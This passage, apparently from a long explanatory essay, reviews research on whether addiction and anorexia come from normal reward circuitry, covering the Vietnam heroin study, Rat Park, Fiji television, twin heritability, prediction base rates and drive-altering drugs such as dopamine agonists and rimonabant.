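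Researchers try to get around the problem by studying people who have recovered. Women who had recovered from purely restrictive anorexia also had low levels of this product. In another study, recovered women had more available D2 and D3 receptors in part of the striatum than healthy women did, the opposite of the usual finding in cocaine users. If starvation alone had caused these differences, one might expect them to disappear with recovery.

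But starvation may leave lasting effects. Dopamine receptors are still reaching adult levels in the teenage years, and Frank suggests that a long period of food restriction at that age could disrupt their development. A difference that remains after recovery might therefore be a result of starvation rather than a cause of the illness. People who recover and people who stay ill may also have differed from the start.

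In *Association of Brain Reward Response With Body Mass Index*, Frank, Shott and colleagues (2021) looked for the effects of eating habits across several disorders. They used a sugar-tasting task like the one in the 2018 study of adolescents, with 120 healthy women and 197 women whose eating disorders ranged from severe restriction to binge eating. The response to prediction errors was again largest in women with anorexia. Among the women with eating disorders, the response was smaller in those with a higher body mass index, with a correlation of −0.29 in the left nucleus accumbens.

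Frank and colleagues conclude that extreme eating changes the brain's response. Animal experiments support this, because food restriction makes the dopamine system more reactive and overfeeding makes it less so. If they are right, the patients may have had ordinary responses before they fell ill. However, the correlation explains only about 8 percent of the variation, and the researchers scanned each woman only once, so women born with a strong response might instead be more likely to restrict their food.

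The healthy women showed no reliable link between weight and brain response. This result would be more informative if their weights had varied more. Their average body mass index was 21.5 and most were within two points of it, whereas the averages for the patient groups ranged from 16 to 33.

The study also complicates Frank's theory that fear overrides hunger. In the eating-disorder group as a whole, which included women who binged, influence seemed to run from the striatum to the hypothalamus, as it had in the adolescents with anorexia. The direction alone therefore can't explain why some women starve and others binge. Frank and colleagues suggest the pathway is stronger in anorexia.

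Patients' sisters who don't have anorexia would make a useful comparison, because they share many of the patients' genes and much of their upbringing but have not starved. Scanning girls before any of them diets would be better still. But anorexia is rare enough that researchers would have to scan roughly 5,000 girls and follow them for years to get 50 patients.

### How far the circuitry is normal

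The claim that addiction arises from normal circuitry is strongest for the time before heavy use begins. Researchers have found no lesion that identifies future addicts, and the differences that exist before heavy use also occur in siblings who never become addicted. For some people the claim is no longer true later, most clearly for heavy drinkers whose brains alcohol has injured. Drugs are also an unusual input, even to a normal circuit. Gambling disorder is better evidence in this respect because it involves no drug.

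It is plausible that the brain circuitry behind anorexia is normal, but this is less certain than for addiction. The known genetic risks are mostly common variants that healthy people also carry, but these explain only a small part of why some people develop anorexia and others don't. Brain scans of people who are starving, or once starved, can't show what their brains were like beforehand.

The larger argument depends only on the weaker claim that the people who fall ill were within the normal range when the illness began. If ordinary drives and ordinary learning can lead someone at one end of that range to a motivation that harms them, then no part had to break first. But most people with the same design can try drugs or go on a diet without developing either disorder. The evidence therefore supports the claim that such motivations can arise from normal parts, but not that they usually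 will. It also leaves open whether measuring the variation closely enough could show in advance who was at risk. For eating disorders, genetic scores remain too weak for clinical prediction, according to a report on the 2026 study by the medical news service epocrates.

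## Can environment and upbringing predict who is affected?

If where people live, who raised them and what has happened to them largely determine who develops addiction or anorexia, someone who knew enough about a person's life might predict either illness without examining that person's brain. The evidence on surroundings is better for addiction than for anorexia, because a war once changed thousands of people's access to a drug without changing their genes.

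### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

In 1971 two members of Congress returned from Vietnam and claimed that 10 to 15 percent of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes the alarm this caused. The army was about to bring 200,000 troops home, and officials expected those who were addicted to overwhelm treatment clinics and turn to crime. Earlier research gave them reason to worry, because it had found that more than 90 percent of people treated for heroin addiction in the United States used the drug again within a year.

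President Nixon's drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, had the army test soldiers' urine before they flew home. Anyone who tested positive for opiates had to stay two more weeks to come off them. Jaffe also asked the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards. She took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive that month. Her team interviewed 95 percent of them 8 to 12 months after their return and collected urine samples from 92 percent. These are the results for the random sample.

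| Outcome | Share of the men |
|---|---|
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Had opiate withdrawal symptoms in Vietnam for two days or more | about 20% |
| Used heroin at all after returning home | 10% |
| Became addicted again after returning home | just under 1% |

Two years later, only 2 percent of the sample were addicted. Most of the men said they could easily have bought heroin where they lived. They had stayed away from it because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because their friends and families strongly disapproved.

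Heroin in Vietnam was about 90 percent pure and cost about $6 a day, so most users could smoke it. A street bag at home cost $20 and was about 10 percent pure, which made injection the only economical way to use it. The men had also left a war that many no longer believed in. Because all of this changed at once, the study can't show how much each change contributed.

The men's recovery is also easy to overstate. Most had smoked heroin for less than a year, and less than daily, so their addictions were milder than those of people who had injected it for years at home. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other treated patients. Use of cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates continued at similar rates after the war, and heavy drinking increased. Three years after their return, more than a third of the veterans had a serious alcohol problem, and those who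 had used heroin were especially likely to have one. Some seem to have been heavy drinkers who took heroin in Vietnam, where the army restricted alcohol, and went back to drinking at home.

Robins also found that men who became addicted in Vietnam were more likely to have used opiates before they went, usually codeine cough syrup. Opiate use was most common among men who had grown up in big cities, had less schooling and came from families with a history of crime or drug use. The same traits had predicted heroin use in her earlier studies of young Americans. A man's background helped predict his risk, but moving between the United States and Vietnam changed the risk for almost everyone.

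### Housing, company and sweet water

In animal experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and his colleagues in Vancouver built Rat Park, a large enclosure with sawdust, boxes, tubes and a pole to climb. They compared rats that lived there together with rats that lived alone in small metal cages. In popular accounts, the rats in the park refused morphine and the isolated rats became addicted.

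Gage and Sumnall, in *Rat Park*, describe a much less clear result. In the first experiment, the rats spent 57 days with almost nothing to drink except a morphine solution, and the colony rats drank more of it than the isolated ones. The expected difference appeared later, on days when the rats could choose between morphine and water. By the end, the isolated group contained only two females. The researchers also weighed bottles in the cages but counted drops in the colony, so an unnoticed leak could have produced a false difference. In a second experiment, with rats that had never had morphine, housing made a clear difference only when the solution was very sweet.

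The third experiment is more relevant to upbringing. Alexander's team raised rats either in the colony or alone, then moved half of each group to the other housing at 65 days old. Rats that lived in the colony during testing drank less morphine, regardless of where they had grown up. The groups were again very small, but if the result is right, a rat's current surroundings affected its morphine intake more than its early life did.

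Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. *Environment is not the most important variable in determining oral morphine consumption* (Petrie, 1996) reports two attempts, each with 20 rats in a colony and 20 living alone. In the first, the colony rats drank slightly more of the strongest morphine solution, and housing made no significant difference to consumption of the weaker ones. In the second, the isolated rats drank more of the weaker solutions, but the gap was much smaller than in the 1981 experiment, where isolated rats had drunk up to seven times as much as colony rats. Petrie's colony rats drank about as much as Alexander's had, but the isolated rats drank less. Petrie suspected a genetic difference, because the supplier had replaced its breeding colony in November 1979.

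If that suspicion is correct, housing strongly affected one stock of rats but hardly affected another, so it would be hard to predict anything from housing alone. Khoo (2020), in *Have we reproduced Rat Park?*, concludes that nobody has successfully repeated the original experiments directly, but that many other studies support the general idea that company and stimulation reduce drug use. Some studies found no effect, and the results vary with the drug and the animals' genes, age and sex, and can also depend on what the researchers measure. In *Incubation of Oxycodone Craving Following Adult-Onset and Adolescent-Onset Oxycodone Self-Administration*, rats housed in groups took as much oxycodone as rats housed alone. The benefit appeared only after 15 days without the drug, when the group-housed rats that had started in adolescence made less effort to get it.

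Choice experiments have given clearer results. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) tested rats in Serge Ahmed's laboratory. Each day the rats sampled both rewards and then made eight choices between a dose of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four percent preferred the saccharin, and they still did when the researchers raised the cocaine dose sixfold, made the rats wait up to 18 seconds for the sweet water, or required more lever presses for each reward. Eleven of the rats had previously had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and none of them preferred it to saccharin, although their daily intake had risen from about 7 to 26 milligrams.

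Company can also be an effective alternative to drugs for rats. Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) let rats press one lever for a drug or another to open a door and spend time with a companion. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), the rats opened the door more than 90 percent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports that rats with high addiction scores also preferred the companion. The preference weakened when the social reward came after a delay or with a shock.

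How the rats gave up the drug affected how much they sought it later. When the experimenters took methamphetamine away, males pressed the drug lever about 15 times in a test on the first day and about 35 times two weeks later. Males that had given it up for company pressed about 20 times in both tests. Craving also grows during abstinence in some people, and if company prevented this in them, it would matter for treatment. Venniro cautions that human social lives are far more complicated.

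These experiments are strong evidence that a rat's drug use depends on what else is available. They also limit what researchers can conclude from a typical drug experiment, in which the animal has a lever for cocaine and nothing else to do. A researcher who had seen only such experiments would have predicted that most rats would choose cocaine over anything else.

### Television in Fiji

Researchers can't randomly assign girls to grow up among people who admire thinness, so they have looked for places where body ideals changed quickly. Television reached the Fijian province of Nadroga in 1995. Fijians traditionally liked sturdy bodies and hearty appetites, and relatives worried when someone lost weight. By the mid-1990s, doctors had reported only one case of anorexia in the country.

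Anne Becker of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues surveyed 63 schoolgirls within a month of television's arrival and another 65 from the same two schools three years later. The girls, who were about 17 on average, completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to eating, on which a score above 20 suggests a possible problem.

| Measure | 1995 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 20 | 12.7% | 29.2% |
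| Had made themselves vomit to control weight | 0% | 11.3% |
| Reported binge eating | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Lived in a home with a television | 41.3% | 70.8% |

In 1998, 69 percent of the girls said they had dieted, and nearly three-quarters felt too big or fat at least sometimes. In interviews, many said they admired television characters and wanted to look like them, and some connected being slim with getting a good job. This suggests how the drive for approval could lead people to want something new, in this case thinness, within a few years, much as people come to value money in places where it buys things.

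However, the survey had no comparison group without television, and it questioned different girls each time. Fiji was also moving from subsistence farming to a cash economy, which brought young people new pressures and opportunities. Girls whose families owned a television were more likely to have a high score, but after Becker and colleagues adjusted for the year of the survey, the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers hadn't asked about dieting in 1995 because earlier fieldwork had found it rare, so they couldn't measure how much it increased.

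The survey also did not diagnose anorexia, and no girl in either year was thin enough to meet the usual weight criterion. We can conclude little from this, because even if 1 percent of Fijian girls had developed the disorder, a group of 65 would have had about an even chance of containing no cases. The results are reasonable evidence that a change in surroundings can spread the attitudes and behaviour from which some cases of anorexia begin, but they can't show whether more girls went on to starve themselves.

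Becker's team later studied Fijian girls aged 15 to 20 in areas with very different access to television. In a news report on the work, Koval says friends' access to television was the biggest factor in eating-disorder symptoms. If so, a researcher who recorded only what each girl watched at home would miss much of television's influence on her.

Culture may also affect the reasons patients give for not eating. In Hong Kong in the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychiatrist Sing Lee treated many patients who were starving themselves but did not fear becoming fat. They complained of a bloated stomach or no appetite. A prediction based only on the ideal of slimness would have missed these patients.

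### Evolutionary mismatch

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped animals in the conditions where it evolved does harm in new ones. Heroin that is cheap and pure enough to smoke, a cage with a running wheel and a television full of slim actors are all new in evolutionary terms. Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge applied this idea to drugs in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997). They argued that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, did not exist while the brain's reward system was evolving, so a drug gives the brain a false signal that something has helped the person survive or reproduce.

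Hagen and Tushingham (2019) object that this account is widely accepted but untested. Plants make many of the chemicals people use as drugs, largely to defend themselves against the animals that eat them, and the human lineage has encountered such chemicals for hundreds of millions of years. *Psychotropic substance-seeking* makes a similar case, noting that mammals have evolved ways to break these chemicals down. In that time, natural selection could have protected the reward system against them, or even favoured animals that sought some of them out.

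Nesse and Berridge's claim can partly withstand this objection because it is about the purity of drugs and how fast they reach the brain. Chewing coca leaves delivers cocaine slowly and in small amounts, while smoking or injecting the purified drug delivers a large dose to the brain within seconds. Early exposure to coca-like plants would therefore not have prepared human ancestors for crack cocaine.

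This reply also makes the mismatch idea easier to test. Two findings would weaken it: that people who used only whole plants in traditional ways became addicted as often as people who injected or smoked the purified drugs, or that human ancestors regularly took doses as strong and fast-acting as modern ones. Heroin use in Vietnam fits the idea, since many more men used the drug where it was cheap and pure, but the war and the absence of their families could also explain the increase.

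Even if the mismatch theory is correct, it is little help in predicting what will happen. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that rats preferred saccharin to cocaine because the tongue's sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce, so intense sweetness produces an abnormally strong reward signal. By that reasoning, the rats were choosing between two unnatural rewards. Researchers could have used the theory to predict that both might cause trouble, but not that the rats would prefer sweet water. The theory is even less useful for predicting who will be affected, because everyone in a modern city lives with the same mismatch and only some people fall ill.

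### Twins and adopted children

Upbringing might explain some of the differences between people in the same city. But parents pass on genes as well as a home, so a son who drinks heavily like his father may have inherited the tendency, learned it or both. Studying twins, who usually grow up in the same family, helps researchers separate the two influences. Identical twins share almost all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people.

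If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. The simplest version of the calculation divides the differences between people into three parts:

*genes = 2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins)*

*shared family environment = 2 × correlation in fraternal twins − correlation in identical twins*

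*individual experience = 1 − correlation in identical twins*

If the correlation for a disorder is 0.60 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal twins, genes account for 50% of the variation, the shared family environment for 10% and individual experience for 40%. That 40% covers everything else that makes twins in the same family differ, including chance and diagnostic errors.

Verhulst, Neale and Kendler (2015) pooled twin and adoption studies of alcohol problems, Slutske and colleagues (2010) studied gambling disorder in Australian twins, and Bulik and colleagues (2006) studied anorexia in more than 31,000 Swedish twins. Their heritability estimates are surprisingly similar.

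| Disorder | Genes | Shared family environment | Individual experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use disorder | 49% | 10% | 41% |
| Gambling disorder | 49% | about 0% | 51% |
| Anorexia nervosa | 56% | 5% | 38% |

For other drugs, estimates of the genetic share run from about 40 percent for hallucinogens to about 70 percent for cocaine. The anorexia figures are very uncertain because the disorder is rare, so even a large group of twins includes few pairs in which both have had it. The Swedish data were compatible with a genetic share of 0 to 87 percent and a family environment share of 0 to 64 percent.

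Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more directly. In 1973 Donald Goodwin and colleagues studied Danish men adopted early in life and found alcoholism in 18 percent of those with an alcoholic biological parent and 5 percent of the others. In a much larger Swedish study, Kendler and colleagues reported in 2012 that 8.6 percent of adoptees with a biological parent who abused drugs also abused drugs, compared with 4.2 percent of other adoptees. The adoptive home also mattered, since adoptees were about twice as likely to abuse drugs if an adoptive sibling did.

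Anorexia is too rare for an adoption study, so Klump and colleagues measured milder problems, such as worries about weight and binge eating, in adopted and biological sisters. They attributed between 59 and 82 percent of the variation to genes and found no significant effect of a shared home. Milder problems may have different causes from anorexia, so the results support the twin estimates only indirectly.

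The estimates for shared family environment count only influences that make siblings more alike, so parents may matter more than the low figures suggest. If a divorce drives one sister to drink and makes the other determined never to, the calculation attributes its effects to individual experience. Adoption studies may also underestimate the effects of severe neglect, because agencies choose families carefully and few of the children studied grew up in severely neglectful homes. Twin studies usually find that the shared environment has more influence on whether a teenager starts using a drug than on whether an adult becomes dependent.

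The genetic figures are just as easy to misread. An impulsive boy may choose friends who use drugs, and an identical twin would probably choose similar friends. The calculation then counts the friends' influence as genetic, even though he might never have used drugs in another town. Identical twins also tend to spend more time together than fraternal twins, which could make them more alike for non-genetic reasons.

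These percentages describe what causes differences among people living under particular conditions, so they also don't limit how much a new environment can change the number of people affected. If every soldier in a unit had equally easy access to heroin, access could explain none of the differences within the unit, even though nobody there would have become addicted to heroin without it. Robins's sample went from about 20 percent with withdrawal symptoms to under 1 percent addicted in a year, though the men's genes hadn't changed.

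The twin results can also be used to estimate one person's risk. Suppose susceptibility to anorexia follows a bell curve, the most susceptible 1 percent of women develop the disorder, and identical twins' susceptibilities correlate at about 0.6, as in the Swedish estimate. A woman whose identical twin has had anorexia would then have roughly a 19 percent chance of having it too. Her risk would be far higher than 1 percent, but she would still probably be unaffected. Doctors will rarely have better information than the history of someone with the same genes, parents and childhood home.

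### Differences among users

The share of users who become dependent varies widely from drug to drug. Anthony, Warner and Kessler published the best-known American estimates in 1994, calculating what share of people who had ever used each drug had become dependent by the time of the survey. In 2011, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used another national survey to estimate users' lifetime chance of becoming dependent.

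| Drug | Dependent by the time of the survey | Estimated lifetime chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | no estimate |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The gap for tobacco is large partly because many of the users surveyed had not yet had time to become dependent. Both surveys questioned people in households, so they could miss heavy users who were homeless, in prison or dead.

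These rates depend on circumstances as well as on the drug. Nearly half of the soldiers in Robins's sample who used opiates in Vietnam had withdrawal symptoms for two days or more, whereas Anthony and colleagues found dependence in about a quarter of heroin users in the United States. The two studies used different definitions, but heroin's low price and high purity in Vietnam could well have caused a real difference in rates.

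Rats with the same history of cocaine use also differ in how many signs of addiction they show. In *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat* (2004), Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues let rats give themselves cocaine for about three months. They then tested for three signs of addiction: whether a rat kept trying to get cocaine when a signal showed none was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it kept taking the drug when each dose came with an electric shock. About 17 percent of the rats had all three signs, and these rats were also much more likely to relapse after a period without the drug.

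The match with the 17 percent of human cocaine users is partly a coincidence, because the rat figure depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. They counted a rat as having a sign if it scored in roughly the top third of the group, so about a third of the rats would have had each sign whatever the drug did to them. But if the three signs had been unrelated, only about 4 percent of the rats would have had all three. The rat figure is therefore good evidence that the signs tend to occur in the same vulnerable animals.

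Those rats might have differed genetically. *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) describes an experiment at the University of Geneva with mice of an inbred strain, which are almost genetically identical. The mice could press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons with light, and all of them learned to do it. When the lever sometimes also gave them a shock, roughly half stopped and the rest carried on, a difference that genes could hardly explain.

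The mice that carried on had developed a stronger connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps to judge the value of outcomes, to the upper part of the striatum. To test whether this caused the behaviour, the researchers strengthened the connection in mice that had stopped, and those mice began pressing again despite the shocks. Weakening it in the persistent mice had the opposite effect.

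This explains what made the mice persist, but not why the connection strengthened in only some of them. Christian Lüscher, who led the laboratory, said in Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) that the team would study that next. One of the team's hypotheses was that each animal's experiences had changed how its genes worked.

Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, repeated the test with cocaine. Every third infusion came with a shock, and 27 of the 35 mice cut their intake sharply while 8 continued as before. The amount of cocaine a mouse had taken before the shocks did not predict whether it would continue. After the shocks, the strength of the cortical connection correlated strongly with how far each mouse had persisted (about 0.83).

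The researchers also examined other mice that had learned to take cocaine but had never received a shock. In all of these mice, the connection had strengthened onto only one of the two main cell types in the upper striatum. After the shocks, persistent mice had strong connections to both types. Measuring this connection before the shocks began would therefore have been unlikely to identify the eight mice that would persist.

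Mice of the same strain can differ in their position in the womb, their rank among cage-mates and their sensitivity to pain. Any of these might have affected how they responded to the shocks. The word "stochastic" in the 2018 title suggests that chance decided which mice became compulsive, but the effect of an unmeasured cause would look the same as chance.

### Predicting a rate and predicting a person

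A moderately good test can be nearly useless for predicting a rare disorder. Suppose researchers combined family history, temperament, brain scans and home life into a test for future anorexia. It correctly flags 80 percent of the girls who will develop the disorder (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 percent of those who won't (its specificity). These figures are invented, and no existing test comes close to them. In a group of 10,000 girls, 1 percent of whom will develop anorexia, the test would flag 80 of the 100 who will develop it and 990 of the 9,900 who won't, so only about 7 percent of the flagged girls would develop the disorder.

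| | Will develop anorexia | Won't develop anorexia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Test negative | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 positive results, or about 7.5 percent, are correct. That is well above the overall rate of 1 percent, so the test does identify girls at higher risk, and a cheap, harmless prevention programme might be worth offering to all who test positive. But a doctor who told each of these girls she would develop anorexia would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. For half of the positive results to be correct, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.2 percent.

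If the same test were used for a more common disorder, a larger share of its positive results would be correct. If 20 percent of cocaine users become dependent, the test would correctly flag 1,600 people in a group of 10,000 users and wrongly flag 800, so two-thirds of its positive results would be correct. Addiction among people who already use a drug should therefore be easier to predict than anorexia among schoolgirls, even if scientists understood both equally well.

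Predicting how many people will be affected requires much less information than predicting which ones. If each of 1,000 cocaine users has an independent 20 percent chance of becoming dependent, we can be almost certain that between 150 and 250 will, without knowing anything about them as individuals. Insurers use the same arithmetic to set prices for drivers without knowing which of them will crash.

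But this works only when the 20 percent comes from people in similar conditions. The officials who worried about returning soldiers in 1971 relied on a relapse rate of more than 90 percent. That rate was accurate for people treated for heroin addiction in American clinics, but it was far too high for the soldiers because they had taken heroin in a different place, in a different way and for a shorter time.

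Someone trying to predict addiction or anorexia from the innate drives alone would have less information than those officials, who knew that heroin addiction existed and had earlier cases to count. Every rate in this section comes from observing people or animals in which the harmful behaviour had already appeared, and no researcher calculated one from a description of hunger, the wish for approval and how dopamine neurons learn.

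## What happens when medicine changes a drive on purpose?

Doctors prescribe some medicines to change how the circuits behind reward, hunger or fullness work. This is the nearest human parallel to editing a reward function, because someone intends one change in what a person wants and other changes may follow. The parallel is loose because a drug reaches an adult whose motivations have already formed and acts wherever in the body its receptors are, whereas a programmer could change a single line. But researchers know the day a patient started the drug, and they often have a placebo group, which they never have for a person's first cigarette or first diet.

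### Dopamine agonists in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, especially those that supply the upper striatum, so movement becomes slow, stiff and shaky. Doctors can give levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or a dopamine agonist, which activates dopamine receptors directly. Taking levodopa for years often causes involuntary movements, so many doctors preferred to start younger patients on an agonist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved pramipexole and ropinirole, two of the most widely used agonists, for Parkinson's in 1997. Both drugs help patients move more easily, as intended.

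Some patients also started to gamble, shop or eat compulsively, or to pursue sex in ways that damaged their marriages. Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders. José Antonio Molina and colleagues described 12 patients with gambling problems in 2000. In 2003, Erika Driver-Dunckley and colleagues reviewed the records of 1,884 patients at one clinic and found nine who gambled pathologically, eight of them on pramipexole. In 2005, Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported 11 more, all taking an agonist. Seven had begun gambling within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose.

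The nine cases from 2003 were about 0.5 percent of that clinic's patients, which made the problem look rare. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported a much higher rate in the DOMINION study, which the maker of pramipexole funded. They questioned 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada about four disorders, using standard interviews and criteria, whether or not anyone had suspected a problem.

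| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking an agonist |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Problem or pathological gambling | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17.1% | 6.9% |

Gambling problems affected 5 percent of the whole sample, about ten times the share in the 2003 records. Patients rarely volunteer that they have lost their savings, and few would think to blame a drug for tremor. The first series of cases therefore did not appear until three years after the two drugs were approved, and a large count took thirteen years.

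Weintraub and colleagues questioned each DOMINION patient only once, so they could not tell whether the drug or the behaviour came first. Doctors also gave agonists more often to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders. After they adjusted for such differences, patients on an agonist still had about 2.7 times the odds of a disorder. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reported nearly the same gap in Luxembourg as in DOMINION, with disorders in 15.4 percent of patients on agonists and 6.9 percent of the others. The frequency rose over two years among patients who took agonists. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed French patients who had no such disorder at the start. Within five years, about 52 percent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed one, compared with 12 percent of those who never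 had.

The medicine seems to be responsible, rather than the disease itself. In the Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, 12.7 percent of patients had these disorders, against 1.6 percent of people without Parkinson's. The disease could explain that difference, but when Weintraub's group questioned patients who had not yet taken any medicine for it, about a fifth reported some symptom of impulsive behaviour, the same as healthy people who answered the same questions. Agonists also seem to have this effect in people who don't have Parkinson's. Doctors prescribe them for restless legs and benign pituitary tumours, and Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases*, found more impulse control symptoms in patients with hormone disorders who took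 them.

Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai*, had a specialist confirm each suspected case and found a rate of 4.15 percent. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, a Brazilian study, used only a screening questionnaire and found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients. The European survey *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* reported 45 percent, but it included obsessive hobbies and the compulsive taking of Parkinson's medicine, which DOMINION left out. A mild preoccupation with a hobby should not count the same as a compulsion that leads someone to lose their house. The difference between patients who take agonists and those who don't is more reliable than any of these totals.

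### Why the drugs might cause compulsions

Pramipexole and ropinirole bind more tightly to the D3 receptor than to the D2 receptor. D3 receptors are most common in the nucleus accumbens and the areas around it, which have more to do with reward than with movement. Parkinson's disease also damages the dopamine supply to the upper striatum first and largely spares the accumbens until later. A dose large enough to restore movement may therefore overstimulate a reward system that is still close to normal.

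An agonist may also distort learning, because a drug that keeps dopamine receptors active all day could hide the pause in firing that normally follows a missed reward. In 2004 Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly tested patients on a task in which some choices paid off more often than others. Patients were better at learning which choices to make when they had taken their medicine, and better at learning which to avoid when they had not. Most of them took levodopa, so the experiment is better evidence that dopamine drugs can affect learning than that this effect explains the extra risk from agonists.

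In the earlier slot-machine example, halving the effect of each loss raised the learned value of a play from 1 to about 1.8. Suppose an agonist hid most of the pause, so that each loss counted a quarter as much as it should. The learned value would settle at about 3.1, and a ticket costing 2 would appeal to a patient who had never cared for casinos. These fractions are invented, since nobody has measured how much of the pause an agonist hides in a person.

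Thomas Steeves and colleagues used PET scans to compare seven patients who gambled compulsively with seven who did not. While the patients played a card game for money, tracer binding in the lower striatum fell by 13.9 percent in the gamblers and 8.1 percent in the others, which suggests that the gamblers released more dopamine. The sample was tiny, and the gamblers may have responded more strongly even before they took an agonist.

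Most patients on agonists don't have a disorder at any one time, so the drug's effect must also depend on the patient. DOMINION linked the disorders to smoking, being unmarried, being 65 or younger and having a family history of gambling problems. Among the Spanish patients, those with disorders more often had an impulsive personality and earlier episodes of the same kind, and the risk of a disorder rose with the dose. Addictive drugs likewise do the most harm to people who were already susceptible.

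### When patients stop taking an agonist

The compulsions usually fade when patients reduce or stop the drug. Corvol and colleagues saw them resolve gradually, and in PRISM most of the behaviours were less common in people who had stopped taking an agonist than in those still on one. If patients gambled only because they had learned to overvalue gambling, they would keep overvaluing it after stopping the drug until they had lost many more times. A fairly quick recovery fits better with Robinson and Berridge's view that dopamine also strengthens wanting when a person meets a cue. But families often take away credit cards as soon as they discover the problem, which would help under either view.

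Some patients have withdrawal symptoms when they reduce or stop a dopamine agonist. In 2010 Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg named this dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome. Of 26 patients who reduced their dose, five developed anxiety, panic attacks, low mood, sweating and a craving for the drug, and taking more levodopa did not relieve these symptoms. All five already had an impulse control disorder. A few patients could not stop taking the agonist at all. They had come to need a movement medicine to feel normal, much as Koob's theory describes for addictive drugs.

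### Rimonabant

Cannabis makes people hungry by activating the CB1 receptor, which normally responds to cannabis-like chemicals that the brain produces. These chemicals seem to be overactive in people with obesity, so a drug that blocked the receptor might reduce appetite. The French company Sanofi developed such a drug, rimonabant, in 1994. According to *Neutral CB1 Receptor Antagonists as Pharmacotherapies for Substance Use Disorders*, the European Commission approved it in June 2006 for people who were obese, or overweight with related health problems, and it was on sale in 56 countries by 2008.

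People who took 20 milligrams of rimonabant a day lost an average of 4.7 kilograms, significantly more than people on placebo, according to a pooled analysis of trials cited in *A Systematic Review of the European Rapid Alert System*. But up to 10 percent of people in the trials developed depression or other mood changes, and about 1 percent had suicidal thoughts. *Systematic review and meta-analysis on the adverse events of rimonabant treatment* found that people on 20 milligrams were 2.35 times as likely as people on placebo to stop treatment for psychiatric reasons. There was no such increase at 5 milligrams.

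The main obesity trials had excluded people with depressed mood, although depression is common among people who want to lose weight, so the risk in ordinary practice was probably higher than in the trials. In June 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 0 against approval. European regulators suspended sales in October 2008, and the authorisation ended in January 2009. Eric Topol and colleagues later published a trial of 18,695 people that had stopped early because of these concerns. Four people who took rimonabant had killed themselves, compared with one on placebo. These numbers are too small to prove much, but serious psychiatric side effects were also more common, affecting 2.5 percent of people on the drug and 1.3 percent on placebo.

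CB1 receptors are among the most common receptors in the brain. They influence mood and memory as well as appetite, and a drug could not block them only where they affect hunger. A patient who lost interest in food could lose interest in other things too. *The endocannabinoid system in appetite regulation and treatment of obesity* reports that other companies ended their trials of similar drugs after rimonabant was withdrawn.

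### GLP-1 drugs and drinking

After a meal, the gut releases a hormone called GLP-1, which helps control blood sugar and make people feel full. Some neurons produce it too. Semaglutide imitates GLP-1 but lasts for days instead of minutes. The FDA approved it for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021, and many people who took it to lose weight noticed they also wanted less alcohol. In a 2026 survey of 2,009 American adults, nearly half of the people who drank when they began a GLP-1 drug said they had cut back within three months, as Gray (2026) reports in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit*. The survey can't show that the drug was responsible, because someone who starts a weight-loss drug may also decide to drink less to help control their weight.

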